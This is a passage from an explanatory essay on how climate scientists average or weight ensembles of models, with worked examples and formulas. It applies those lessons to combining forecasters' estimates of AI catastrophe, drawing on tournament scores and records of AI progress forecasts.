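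Averaging can also destroy information. If one model puts 100 millimetres of rain in one valley and another puts it in the next valley, their average has 50 millimetres in both, which is a moderately wet day instead of the flood that each model predicts. Rougier calls the ensemble mean "less physical" for this reason, since a mixture of two possible states of the climate need not be a possible state. Knutti and colleagues found that where models disagree about which regions will become wetter and which drier, the changes offset each other in the average, so the true change is very likely to be larger than the average change. *Single Member Selection in Ensemble Forecasting*, which examines the average of nine seasonal rainfall forecasts, suggests averaging the statistics of the simulations instead of the simulations themselves as a partial remedy. In the valley example, that would mean counting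 the floods in each model first and then averaging the counts.

### The case for equal weights

Nobody has found a measure of model quality that everyone accepts. Gleckler, Taylor and Doutriaux (2008), in *Performance metrics for climate models*, ranked 22 CMIP3 models on how well they reproduced the climate of 1980 to 1999, and found that the ranking changed considerably from one variable to the next. Only the average of all the models did well on nearly every variable. Weighting models by how well they reproduce rainfall will therefore favour different models than weighting them by how well they reproduce winds, and both choices are defensible. In Manski's view, projects such as CMIP don't screen out models essentially because there are no agreed criteria for doing so.

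Unequal weights also have to be estimated from data, and there isn't much of it. Weighting twenty models means estimating 19 separate numbers, since the weights must sum to one. Modellers have already tuned their models to much of the available record, so weights based on that record may favour a model because of its tuning or luck. Equal weights can't overfit because they aren't fitted to data, and badly chosen weights can perform worse than equal ones.

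A plain average is also easy to check, because anyone with the model results can reproduce it. A researcher can't adjust the weights until the answer looks right. This matters for the IPCC, which has to report to governments that may distrust each other's scientists.

Equal weights also avoid quarrels between institutions. Modelling centres contribute to CMIP voluntarily, many of them with public money, and a low weight could look like an official verdict that a country's model is poor. Gleckler and colleagues had routinely calculated many of their scores and shown them to other modellers, but had not published them because they feared people would give them too much importance. The IPCC's 2007 report assessed the models as a group and did not rank them. It presented either equally weighted averages or the results of individual models. It did state, however, that the mean should outperform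 single models only to the extent that the models' errors are independent.

### The case against

Some models are better than others. Reichler and Kim found large differences in how well models matched the observed climate, and a steady improvement from one generation to the next. No one proposes giving a model from the mid-1990s the same vote as a current one, and Knutti and colleagues point out that climate scientists already give old models a weight of zero by retiring them. According to Katzenberger and colleagues, the IPCC's 2001 report also dropped two models because they warmed so much. In practice, then, model democracy gives equal votes only to the models that someone has decided to admit.

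Models also repeat each other, and some centres submit several versions of their own. The 22 models that Gleckler and colleagues ranked came from 15 centres. NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies supplied three, and five other centres supplied two each. With one vote per model, the Goddard Institute gets 14% of the votes, about twice the share it would have with one vote per centre. It gets the extra weight because it submitted more versions, although nobody decided that its approach deserved more influence.

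An equally weighted result can change with the set of models included, even when nobody has learned anything new. In the CMIP3 results, projections for 2100 appeared more uncertain under two lower-emission scenarios than under a high one, although uncertainty should grow with warming. Knutti and colleagues attributed this to fewer models having run the high scenario. When they used only the models that had run all three scenarios, the uncertainty for the two lower scenarios shrank considerably.

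### What climate scientists do now

Climate scientists seem to disagree about whether model democracy is still their usual practice. *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles* (Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson, June 2026) describes it as something researchers used to do, and says it is "now widely accepted" that reliable results require weights for both performance and independence. But *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a set of standard tests for climate models, calls model democracy "the prevailing paradigm" and says it persists despite growing evidence against it.

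Both descriptions can be right if the first is about opinion among people who study weighting and the second is about what most users of the models do. In a review published in May, Katzenberger and colleagues support the second, reporting that most studies still take a simple average. Watson-Parris and colleagues also suggest that opinion hasn't changed practice because there is still no consensus on how observations of today's climate should constrain projections in general. Weighting has shown promise in particular applications, and the IPCC's latest report used observations to adjust its ranges for global temperature and sea level, but researchers who want to abandon equal weights still have to choose among many schemes, none of which is standard.

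Manski and two colleagues propose keeping every credible model separate instead of averaging them, and treating each as possibly correct. A government would work out, for each policy and each model, how much worse the policy would do than the best one available if that model were right. It would then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret. This avoids choosing weights, but a single extreme model can determine the policy, so it matters even more which models are admitted.

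### Averaging estimates of AI catastrophe

The identity applies to any numbers, so it applies to probabilities of AI catastrophe too. The average of ten such estimates will have a smaller squared error than the ten estimates have on average. But as the Mars example shows, all ten can still be badly wrong. To expect more from the average, we need some reason to think the errors partly cancel.

The climate evidence for equal weights is less relevant to AI catastrophe than it looks, because a climate model produces a whole map, while an estimate of AI catastrophe is a single number. *Ensemble averaging and the curse of dimensionality* (Christiansen, 2018) reports that the ensemble mean's error is often 30% smaller than the median model's, and attributes this to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Across thousands of places and several variables, no single model is accurate everywhere by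 luck, so the average can beat them all. With a single number, one person among ten can easily beat the average by luck.

Averaging also can't cancel errors, measured against the outcome, when the estimates are for a one-off event such as AI causing human extinction by 2100. Every estimate between 0 and 100% will turn out too high if extinction doesn't happen and too low if it does, so either the lowest or the highest estimate will be closer to the outcome than the average. Errors cancel only over many questions, when people are too high on some and too low on others.

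Disease forecasters have many questions to be scored on, because they predict case numbers every week. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) compares the errors of COVID-19 models, and of an ensemble of them, with those of a naive forecast that nothing will change. The median model's error was 0.87 times that of the naive forecast, the best model's was 0.67 times and the ensemble's was 0.66 times. The ensemble was therefore much more accurate than a typical model, but barely more accurate than the best one. If the errors had been independent and unbiased, averaging even 28 models with errors of 0.95 would have reduced the error to about 0.18. People who estimate AI risk often read the same few arguments, so it would be optimistic to expect their errors to cancel out more than epidemiologists' do.

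As with the moderate wet day, averaging AI forecasts can produce a result that no forecaster believes. Suppose one person thinks dangerous AI systems have a 90% chance of being built and, if built, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while another puts these chances at 10% and 90%. Both put the chance of catastrophe at 9%. Averaging each step before multiplying gives 50% × 50% = 25%, while averaging the two final probabilities gives 9%.

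Equal weighting also works only if nobody can pad the list of members. Padding CMIP takes a lot of work, because a centre has to have a working climate model and run the core experiments, but publishing a p(doom) takes only a minute. The table below starts with five invented estimates of the same event, 0.5%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%, and adds three similar ones from either side.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Mean if the three newcomers share one vote |
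|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 9.5% | 5% | – |
| With three pessimists added (50%, 55%, 60%) | 26.6% | 20% | 17.1% |
| With three optimists added (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%) | 6.0% | 1.25% | 8.0% |

Adding three pessimistic models nearly triples the mean, but adding three optimistic ones reduces it by only about a third. Even three estimates of zero would lower it only to 5.9%, because a probability can't be negative and the 30% estimate still counts. The median is no safer, since it rises fourfold with the pessimistic models and falls fourfold with the optimistic ones. Giving the three added models a single vote between them limits the change in the mean, but this requires a justification for treating them as one model.

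Surveys and tournaments already offer some protection against padding. Grace and colleagues surveyed only published researchers and counted each respondent once. These rules don't make the list of respondents representative, but the organisers set them before they knew the answers. Explicit risk models have no such rules. Carlsmith's six-premise argument and his three-premise version both give about 5%, and a careless compiler could enter them as two models that agree. Allowing one entry per team would prevent that, but it wouldn't stop ten separate people who have all read Carlsmith from each entering 5%.

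## Weighting climate models by their fit to observations

Climate scientists who reject model democracy usually start by giving more weight to models that match observations better, which they call performance weighting. Filippo Giorgi and Linda Mearns proposed an early version, "reliability ensemble averaging", in 2002. It gave a model more weight if it reproduced the present climate with little bias and if its projected change was close to the other models' projections. The second condition is hard to defend, because an outlying model can be right. Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti (2017), in *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*, warn that rewarding low bias in this way may discount outlying projections.

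A later method, ClimWIP (Climate model Weighting by Independence and Performance), does not reward agreement between models. *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence* (Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues, 2017) sets out its formula and applies it to September sea ice in the Arctic, when the ice is near its yearly minimum. Some models simulate almost no September ice today, while others project more in 2100 than the Arctic has now.

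### From observations to weights

A researcher first has to decide which observations a model should match. For sea ice, Knutti and colleagues chose the average September extent from 1980 to 2013, the trend in that extent, the map of average temperatures for each month, and how much those temperatures vary from year to year. They had physical reasons for these choices. Ice reflects sunlight and open water absorbs it, so melting leads to more melting. A model in which this feedback is strong loses ice quickly in the past and the future. Comparing the temperature maps guards against giving too much weight to a model that has the right amount of ice by luck in an otherwise unrealistic Arctic.

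For each of these quantities, the researchers measured a model's distance from the observations by squaring the differences, averaging them and taking the square root. Ice is measured in square kilometres and temperature in degrees, so they divided each distance by the median distance for that quantity before combining the four into a single number, D. A model that matched the observations exactly would have a D of zero.

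The next step turns distance into weight:

weight ∝ exp(−D² / σ²)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the researcher later scales the weights to add up to one. (The full formula also divides by a term that reduces the weight of near-duplicate models.) As D grows, the weight falls slowly at first and then very fast, along a bell curve, and the constant σ sets how fast. Suppose models A, B and C have distances of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and project 3°C, 4°C and 5°C of warming.

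| σ | Weight of A (D = 0.5) | Weight of B (D = 1.0) | Weight of C (D = 1.5) | Weighted warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.6% | 33.5% | 31.9% | 4.0°C |
| 2 | 41.1% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 3.8°C |
| 1 | 62.2% | 29.4% | 8.4% | 3.5°C |
| 0.4 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 3.0°C |

With a σ of 5 the three models have nearly equal weights, and with a σ of 0.4 the result is model A's projection. The observations, the models and their ranking are the same in every row. A researcher free to choose σ could therefore get any answer between 3°C and 4°C and truthfully describe it as based on the models' fit to observations.

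### Choosing σ with a perfect-model test

Climate scientists can't yet check projections for 2100 against the real climate, so they choose σ with a perfect-model test. They pick one model and treat its run as the real world. They weight the other models by how well each matches the chosen model's simulated past, then compare the weighted projection with the chosen model's simulated future. They repeat the test with each of the other models as the real world.

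Knutti and colleagues first measured how closely the weighted projections correlated with the hidden outcomes, and small values of σ did best. But correlation ignores constant biases and the uncertainty range around the projection, so they also counted how often the hidden outcome fell within the projection's 5–95% range, which should happen about 90% of the time. With σ below about 0.37 it happened less often, so the ranges were too narrow. They used 0.37, the strongest weighting that kept the ranges wide enough.

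The result depends on which models are included. Some models in the archive are closely related, and it is easy to predict a model's future if a near-duplicate is still in the ensemble. When Knutti and colleagues kept only one model per institution, the test gave a σ of 0.57, which would make the uncertainty ranges about 20% wider. The change has a larger effect on the weights of individual models. If the squared distances of two models differ by 0.3, the better one gets about nine times the weight of the other with a σ of 0.37, but only about two and a half times with 0.57. Knutti and colleagues thought that 0.57 might be too cautious, because it makes the ranges wide enough to capture models with extreme behaviour, but they conceded that there is no objective way to decide.

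A perfect-model test also shows only whether a method can predict the results of other climate models. If all the models share a mistaken link between past and future ice, the method will pass the test and still fail on the real Arctic. A more convincing test would use observations up to 1990 to weight the models and then check the projection for 2020. Knutti and colleagues explain that this is rarely possible because the records before 1990 are short and often poor, thirty years may be too little for the warming signal to stand out from natural variability, and modellers have already used the data since 1990 to develop their models. There is also only one real Earth, so a good result could be luck. They regard passing the perfect-model test as necessary for any weighting method, but not as proof that it works.

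### Arctic sea ice and global warming

The unweighted models' range for September Arctic sea ice in 2100 was too wide to support any conclusion. Weighting narrowed the 5–95% range to between zero and about 4 million square kilometres under a moderate-emissions scenario, which points to an Arctic nearly free of ice in September. It also raised the projected warming of the central Arctic by up to 2°C compared with the plain average.

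Keeping every model and subtracting its present error from its projection would be simpler, but it doesn't work for ice because ice area can't fall below zero. A model that has only 1 million square kilometres of ice today cannot lose 3 million, however strongly it responds to warming. Weighting avoids this problem by relying on models that start with a realistic amount.

Knutti and colleagues repeated the calculation with each of the four quantities alone. The ice declined either faster than in the plain average or at about the same rate, so the direction of the result didn't depend on one choice. They found that using the observed ice trend alone was risky because part of the recent decline may be natural variability, in which case the weights would favour models that lose ice too quickly.

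In *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) applied the method to global temperature. Several models in CMIP's sixth phase simulate more warming than most of their predecessors, and Brunner and colleagues wanted to know whether those models should get equal weight. They compared 129 runs of 33 models with two reconstructions of the weather from 1980 to 2014.

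The temperature trend had the strongest correlation with future warming, but it differed about as much between runs of the same model as between models. A model could therefore get a high weight because one run happened to match the observations. To reduce this risk, Brunner and colleagues combined the trend with four other quantities: the geographical patterns of temperature and of air pressure, and the year-to-year variability of each. They removed the global average from the patterns, since a model that is too warm or too cold everywhere today doesn't tend to warm more or less in future. To set σ, they chose the strongest weighting for which 80% of the hidden outcomes fell within the 10–90% range.

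| Quantity | Weighted mean | Likely (66%) range | Effect of weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming by 2081–2100, very high emissions | 3.7°C | 3.1–4.6°C | Mean falls from 4.1°C; range 13% narrower |
| Warming by 2081–2100, low emissions | 1.0°C | 0.7–1.4°C | Mean falls |
| Transient climate response | 1.9°C | 1.6–2.1°C | Range 46% narrower |

The warming in the first two rows is relative to 1995–2014. The transient climate response is the warming at the time carbon dioxide doubles, if it rises by 1% a year. The averages fell because some of the models with the most warming matched the past poorly and received low weights. For very high emissions, weighting lowered the central estimate by 0.4°C but narrowed the range only a little. Scientists later reached a similar conclusion about the hottest models using evidence on climate sensitivity from outside the models.

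Weighting can also have a small effect. Sanderson and colleagues produced a single set of weights for use across many projections in the United States' fourth National Climate Assessment. They based the weights on how well models reproduced 12 aspects of the North American climate, from average rainfall to the coldest night. The weights changed projected temperature and rainfall only moderately, partly because the rewards for skill and for being unlike other models tended to offset each other. Stronger weighting, or weights designed for one particular projection, had more effect. Knutti and colleagues favour designing weights for a particular projection because they think no model is best at everything, and a model that simulates sea ice poorly may simulate something else well.

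### Scoring each model or scoring the average

ClimWIP scores each model individually. Other methods find the weights that make the combined average fit observations best, regardless of the quality of the individual models. Grusdt and colleagues call these approaches individual and ensemble performance weighting, and formulate both in Bayesian statistics, where one starts with a prior belief and revises it using the data.

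In individual weighting, a model's weight is the probability of the observations if that model is right, multiplied by the model's prior probability:

weight of model i ∝ P(observations | model i) × P(model i)

If all models have the same prior, only the first term matters. If the observations also follow a bell curve around the model's values, that term takes the form exp(−D²/σ²). The ClimWIP performance formula is therefore a special case, in which σ is the size of error to expect from a good model.

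In ensemble weighting, the researcher considers a whole set of weights, w, and uses it to build a combined model:

combined model = w₁ × model 1 + w₂ × model 2 + … + w_N × model N

P(w | observations) ∝ P(observations | combined model) × P(w)

The result is a probability for every possible set of weights, whereas individual weighting gives just one set. Researchers usually estimate these probabilities by having a computer draw thousands of sets and keep more of those that fit the observations well.

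The two approaches can give very different answers. Suppose the observed value is 3, model A gives 2 and model B gives 5. With a σ of 1, individual weighting gives A about 95% of the weight, because its error is half the size of B's, and the weighted average is 2.1. Ensemble weighting picks the combination closest to 3, which is two-thirds A and one-third B and matches the observation exactly. Model B gets a third of the weight because its error has the opposite sign to A's. This makes sense if the errors will still offset each other in 2100, but a single observation can't show whether they will. Real studies use maps with thousands of points, where errors are much less likely to cancel by accident.

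The weights also depend on whether researchers score several quantities together or one at a time. Grusdt and colleagues invented data for two models, one much better at temperature and the other slightly better at air pressure. When they fitted the weights to both quantities at once, the first model received 79% of the weight. When they fitted the weights separately and averaged the results, it received 60%, and the combined model had a larger total error (0.23 compared with 0.21). Another practical advantage of ensemble weighting is that it automatically splits a model's weight among copies of that model.

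### How a prior can narrow the range

Ensemble weighting needs a prior over sets of weights. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random weights that add up to one. A parameter called α controls how even the weights are. A very small α gives nearly all the weight in each draw to a single model, while a large α makes the weights almost equal. Whatever the value of α, each model's weight averages 1/N over many draws, where N is the number of models, so every choice of α looks neutral.

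But the choice strongly affects the uncertainty range. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and the highest model, and it reaches either extreme only if one model has all the weight. Weighted averages therefore vary less than the models do, even before anyone has looked at an observation. The variance of the Dirichlet distribution shows by how much:

standard deviation of the weighted averages = standard deviation of the models / √(Nα + 1)

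With 38 models and an α of 1, the divisor is √39, or about 6.2, so the range shrinks to less than a sixth of its width without any data. With an α of 1/38, the divisor is √2, or about 1.4.

Grusdt and colleagues found this effect in real projections when they weighted 38 CMIP6 models using outside evidence on climate sensitivity and compared the result with a projection that used the prior weights alone. With an α of 1/N, the 90% range of the unweighted models was between 1.26 and 1.56 times as wide as the range from the prior alone. With an α of 1, the range was extremely narrow and nearly the same with the evidence as without it. A reader who saw only the final projection would have thought the precision came from the evidence, when it came from averaging. Grusdt and colleagues recommend an α of 1/N and ask researchers to publish the projection from the prior weights next to the final one,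 so readers can see how much of the narrowing is due to data.

### Two meanings of "Bayesian model averaging"

Statisticians and some climate scientists use the term "Bayesian model averaging" for different methods. In its original sense, which Sanderson and colleagues use, it is a form of individual weighting in which each model's weight is the probability that the model is the true one, given the data. The forecast is a mixture of the models' separate forecasts. If one model predicts about 2°C, another about 4°C, and each has a probability of 50%, the mixture has peaks near 2°C and 4°C and very little probability at 3°C.

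Some climate studies instead use "Bayesian model averaging" to mean ensemble weighting, which chooses weights so that the average of the models fits the observations. In the example, the combined model would predict 3°C, which is unlikely under either model. Grusdt and colleagues trace this usage to a 2005 paper by Adrian Raftery and others on forecasting surface temperatures, although that paper's method mixed the models' separate forecasts and so gave wider ranges. Readers of a study that reports Bayesian model averaging have to check which method it used, because only a mixture preserves the disagreement between models.

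The original method multiplies the probabilities of all the data points, so small advantages compound. If one model is 1% more probable than another at each of 1,000 independent points, it ends up about 20,000 times more probable overall. But neighbouring points on a climate map are not independent. A model that is too warm in Lyon will probably be too warm in Geneva, and treating such points as separate evidence makes the best-fitting model look far more certain than it is. ClimWIP avoids this by reducing each model's errors to a single distance and setting σ with a perfect-model test.

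### Does a good past predict a good future?

Weighting models by fit assumes that a model's fit to past observations is informative about its projections, and the evidence for this is mixed. In their earlier work on CMIP3, Knutti and colleagues compared the models' errors in present temperature with the warming they projected by the end of the century. Globally, the correlation was close to zero. At individual places on land it rarely exceeded 0.4, so present temperature usually explained less than a fifth of the differences between the models' projections. With so few models, chance alone would have produced correlations of about that size.

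They also checked whether models that fit observations well agree with each other more than models in general do. They ranked 22 models on 37 observed quantities and compared the rainfall changes projected by the better half. These projections agreed hardly more than those of a random half would have. Small groups of good models did appear to agree more, but most of this was a statistical artefact, because the standard deviation of a small sample tends to underestimate the true spread (by roughly 20% for two models).

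Grusdt and colleagues' weights noticeably lowered the projected warming but reduced the error for global temperatures between 1950 and 2014 by only 0.4%. The weighted and unweighted ensembles therefore fit the historical record almost equally well, even though they projected different amounts of warming.

Defenders of weighting reply that the correlation depends on what one compares. Even in CMIP3, Knutti and colleagues found several strong links, such as those between past and future loss of sea ice and between the size of the seasonal cycle and climate sensitivity. For CMIP6, *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming* reports that the warming trend from 1970 to 2014 correlates well with future warming, and that weights based on the trend did well in tests that treated each simulation in turn as the real world. So the objection is decisive against weights based on a general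 score for realism, but much weaker against weights based on a quantity with a known physical link to the projection. It still applies to the second kind because a formula for clouds that works today may fail in a warmer climate, and a process that is minor now, such as the release of carbon from warming soils, may become important.

### Tuning and errors that cancel

Weighting models by the observations used to tune them counts the same data twice. Katzenberger and colleagues add that the problem is worse when the reference is a reanalysis, because a reanalysis is partly model output. A model's agreement with the past can also come partly from its inputs. Many historical simulations use measured carbon dioxide concentrations, so they can match the record even if the model's carbon cycle is poor.

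Tuning has limits. A full climate model takes so much computing time that a group can often run only a few to a few tens of trial versions before it settles on one, as Knutti and colleagues reported in their CMIP3 work. The group can't make the model fit every observation at once. Researchers can also test models on climates very different from today's, such as the last ice age, although the evidence about those climates is less precise and some models respond differently to the same warming or cooling influence in an ice age than they do now.

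Another argument for weighting, from the sea ice study, is that a bad fit is informative even if a good one isn't. If a model can't reproduce the present Arctic even though its developers had every opportunity to tune it, something is probably seriously wrong with it. This supports giving very poor models little or no weight, but gives less reason to prefer the best model to the third best. Katzenberger and colleagues mention a proposal by Mendlik and Gobiet to remove only severely unrealistic models.

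Errors within a model can also cancel. In simulations of the twentieth century, for example, too much aerosol cooling can offset too much climate sensitivity. Katzenberger and colleagues describe a similar case in CMIP6, where errors in cloud cover partly offset errors in how much liquid water the clouds contain. The clouds' overall effect on radiation then looks more accurate than their cover or water content, and weighting by that overall effect would give a model more weight because its errors cancel.

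One remedy is to add up the absolute errors, so that they can't cancel. Di Luca and colleagues developed a score for extreme heat that does this for four components: the long-term average temperature, the seasonal cycle, the difference between day and night, and the unusual warmth of the day itself. If a model is 2°C too warm on average and its summers are 1.5°C too cool relative to the rest of its year, its net error on a summer day is 0.5°C, but its additive error is 3.5°C.

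Brunner and colleagues combined five quantities because a model is less likely to match all five by accident than to match just one. But as a score includes more quantities, the models' total scores usually become more similar, and their weights become closer to equal.

### When weighting does worse than equal votes

In *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections*, Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010) used a simple statistical imitation of climate projections to test how much harm badly chosen weights can do. They combined two imaginary models of known quality using equal, best possible, random and worst possible weights. They found that, compared with equal weights, wrong weights can easily reduce accuracy by more than the best weights improve it, particularly where natural variability is large.

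A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Suppose the errors of two models are independent and average out to zero, with expected squared errors of a and b. If the first model has weight w, the expected squared error of the weighted average is:

w²a + (1 − w)²b

The table sets a to 1 and uses two values for the worse model. "Random" means every value of w between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

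| Weights | Squared error if b = 2 | Squared error if b = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| Best possible | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Random | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| All on the worse model | 2.00 | 9.00 |

When one model's squared error is twice the other's, weighting them with perfect knowledge of their quality reduces the error by only 11% compared with equal weighting. The reduction is 64% when one model's squared error is nine times the other's. Random weights increase the error by a third either way. In this simple case, the possible reduction exceeds the increase from random weights only if the worse model's squared error is at least 3.7 times the better one's.

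Natural variability weakens the case for weighting. If it adds 5 to each model's squared error, errors of 1 and 2 become 6 and 7. The best possible weights then reduce the squared error of the average by only 0.6% compared with equal weights, because both models' errors are mostly noise, and the best way to reduce noise is to average it evenly.

Weigel's *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales* describes an analysis of 40 years of seasonal forecasts of summer temperature from two systems, one European and one British. An equally weighted combination was clearly better than either system alone, and weights based on all 40 years improved it further. But when the researchers estimated the weights from fewer than 20 years of forecasts, the weighted combination did worse than the equal one. Seasonal forecasts can be checked within months, whereas someone weighting models for the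 year 2100 doesn't have even one completed forecast of that length. Weigel concluded that the risk from weighting is probably larger than the benefit unless there is a clear relation between what we observe and what we want to predict.

Knutti and colleagues argued in the sea ice study, published several years later, that this danger is serious mainly when there are few models or when a handful of them have most of the weight. If the chosen observations are unrelated to the projection, the weights are in effect random, and random weights change little in a large ensemble. The arithmetic partly supports this. With two equally good models and independent errors, replacing equal weights with random ones raises the squared error of the average from 0.50 to 0.67 times that of a single model. With 20 models, it rises from 0.05 to about 0.10, a larger relative increase but a much smaller absolute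 one. A large ensemble doesn't help if σ is very small, because only a few models then have any influence.

Knutti and colleagues also argue that equal weights can do harm, for instance when a model that has already lost its summer ice counts as much as the others in projecting the future of that ice. They ask anyone who uses weights to publish the unweighted result as well, to give a physical reason for using each quantity, and to repeat the calculation with other quantities, datasets and periods. If the result changes much, σ is probably too small. When nobody knows which observations matter, they think equal weights are perhaps the safest option.

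## Whether AI risk estimates can be scored on their record

Weighting climate models by performance makes sense only if a model's fit to past observations is some guide to the accuracy of its projections. Weighting estimates of AI catastrophe the same way would require a record of forecasts that have since proved right or wrong, and a reason to expect that people who did well on those forecasts are closer to the truth about catastrophe. Such a record now exists, but it covers only a few years.

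### The 2022 tournament after three years

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions to 169 superforecasters and experts between June and October 2022. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. The organisers published the scores that September, with a summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

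Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best of these groups from the worst, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

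The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. Some of the errors cancel over the 38 questions, as they do in a climate ensemble.

The two groups were further apart on AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

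| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Bayesian weighting would multiply each group's four probabilities together. The outcomes are about 65 times more probable under the experts' forecasts, so the experts would get 98% of the weight. The AI experts' median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 is 3%, and the superforecasters' is 0.38%. The combined estimate would be about 3.0% with Bayesian weights, compared with 1.7% if the two groups counted equally.

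That calculation has the same flaw as one that treats Lyon and Geneva as independent evidence about a climate model. All four outcomes have a common cause: AI in general improved faster than people expected. They are therefore closer to one observation than to four. If we use only the ratio of the two averages, the experts get 72% of the weight and the estimate is 2.3%. The weights also depend on which questions are scored. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50.

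Across all the questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave similar estimates, so weighting them by accuracy would hardly change the tournament's result. Nobody knows yet whose estimates are right, so the finding can't show whether skilled forecasters are more likely to be right about extinction. The test is also fairly weak. A score based on 38 questions, many unrelated to AI, measures skill imprecisely, which pushes any correlation towards zero.

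Climate scientists were similarly disappointed by the CMIP3 models' errors in present temperature as a guide to their projections, and turned to observations physically linked to the projection. For AI catastrophe, the obvious record to check is that of forecasts about AI progress.

### Forecasts of AI progress since then

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it on several measures.

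| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

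The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the older, slower trend. Extending the recent trend would have worked better, as it did in the tournament.

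*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Scott Alexander, 2026) calls AI a forecasting anomaly because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Alexander adds that some experts don't think there is an anomaly. A single 5% event happening is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since one in 20 such events should happen. Errors in the same direction on many questions look worse, but if they all come from one misjudgement about the speed of AI progress, they are partly the same error counted many times.

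Some forecasts were too slow, but *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. In this scenario, AI automates the writing of code and then advances to superintelligence within a single year. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They raised this to about 75% in July. The scenario underestimated revenue, however. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, as Todd notes, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

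Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen in 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine-learning research but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. They did worse on revenue and public opinion. They expected three leading AI companies to have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, about half the actual $30.4 billion, and they overestimated threefold the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem.

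The people who expected fast progress have done better on the whole than those who expected slow progress, and they also tend to be more worried about catastrophe. Their record is only a limited reason to give their estimates of catastrophe more weight. In Carlsmith's chain of six premises, a good record on benchmarks is relevant to the first premise, that certain powerful AI systems will be possible by 2070, but much less relevant to whether those systems would seek power or whether governments would stop them. The trend rule predicted the answers to the tournament's questions as well as the people did, yet it gives no estimate of catastrophe.

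The survey also gives some reason to doubt that accuracy carries over from one step of the chain to the next. Its respondents predicted benchmark scores much better than revenue or public opinion, and catastrophe depends on far more human behaviour than revenue does. Epoch AI also found that respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.39).

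The record weakens the argument of anyone who thought catastrophe unlikely because they expected slow progress. This gives them a reason to change their estimate, regardless of how much weight other people's estimates deserve. The correction applies to the part of the estimate that depends on the pace of progress. A forecaster can adopt the predicted dates of people with better records and keep their own view of what powerful AI systems would do.

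### Can a record expose an exaggerated risk?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that forecasters can show skill at predicting AI milestones, but deny that any record can justify trust in an estimate of extinction. If someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe it, because elections are too unlike alien landings. They argue that human extinction from AI is just as unlike anything on which forecasters have been scored.

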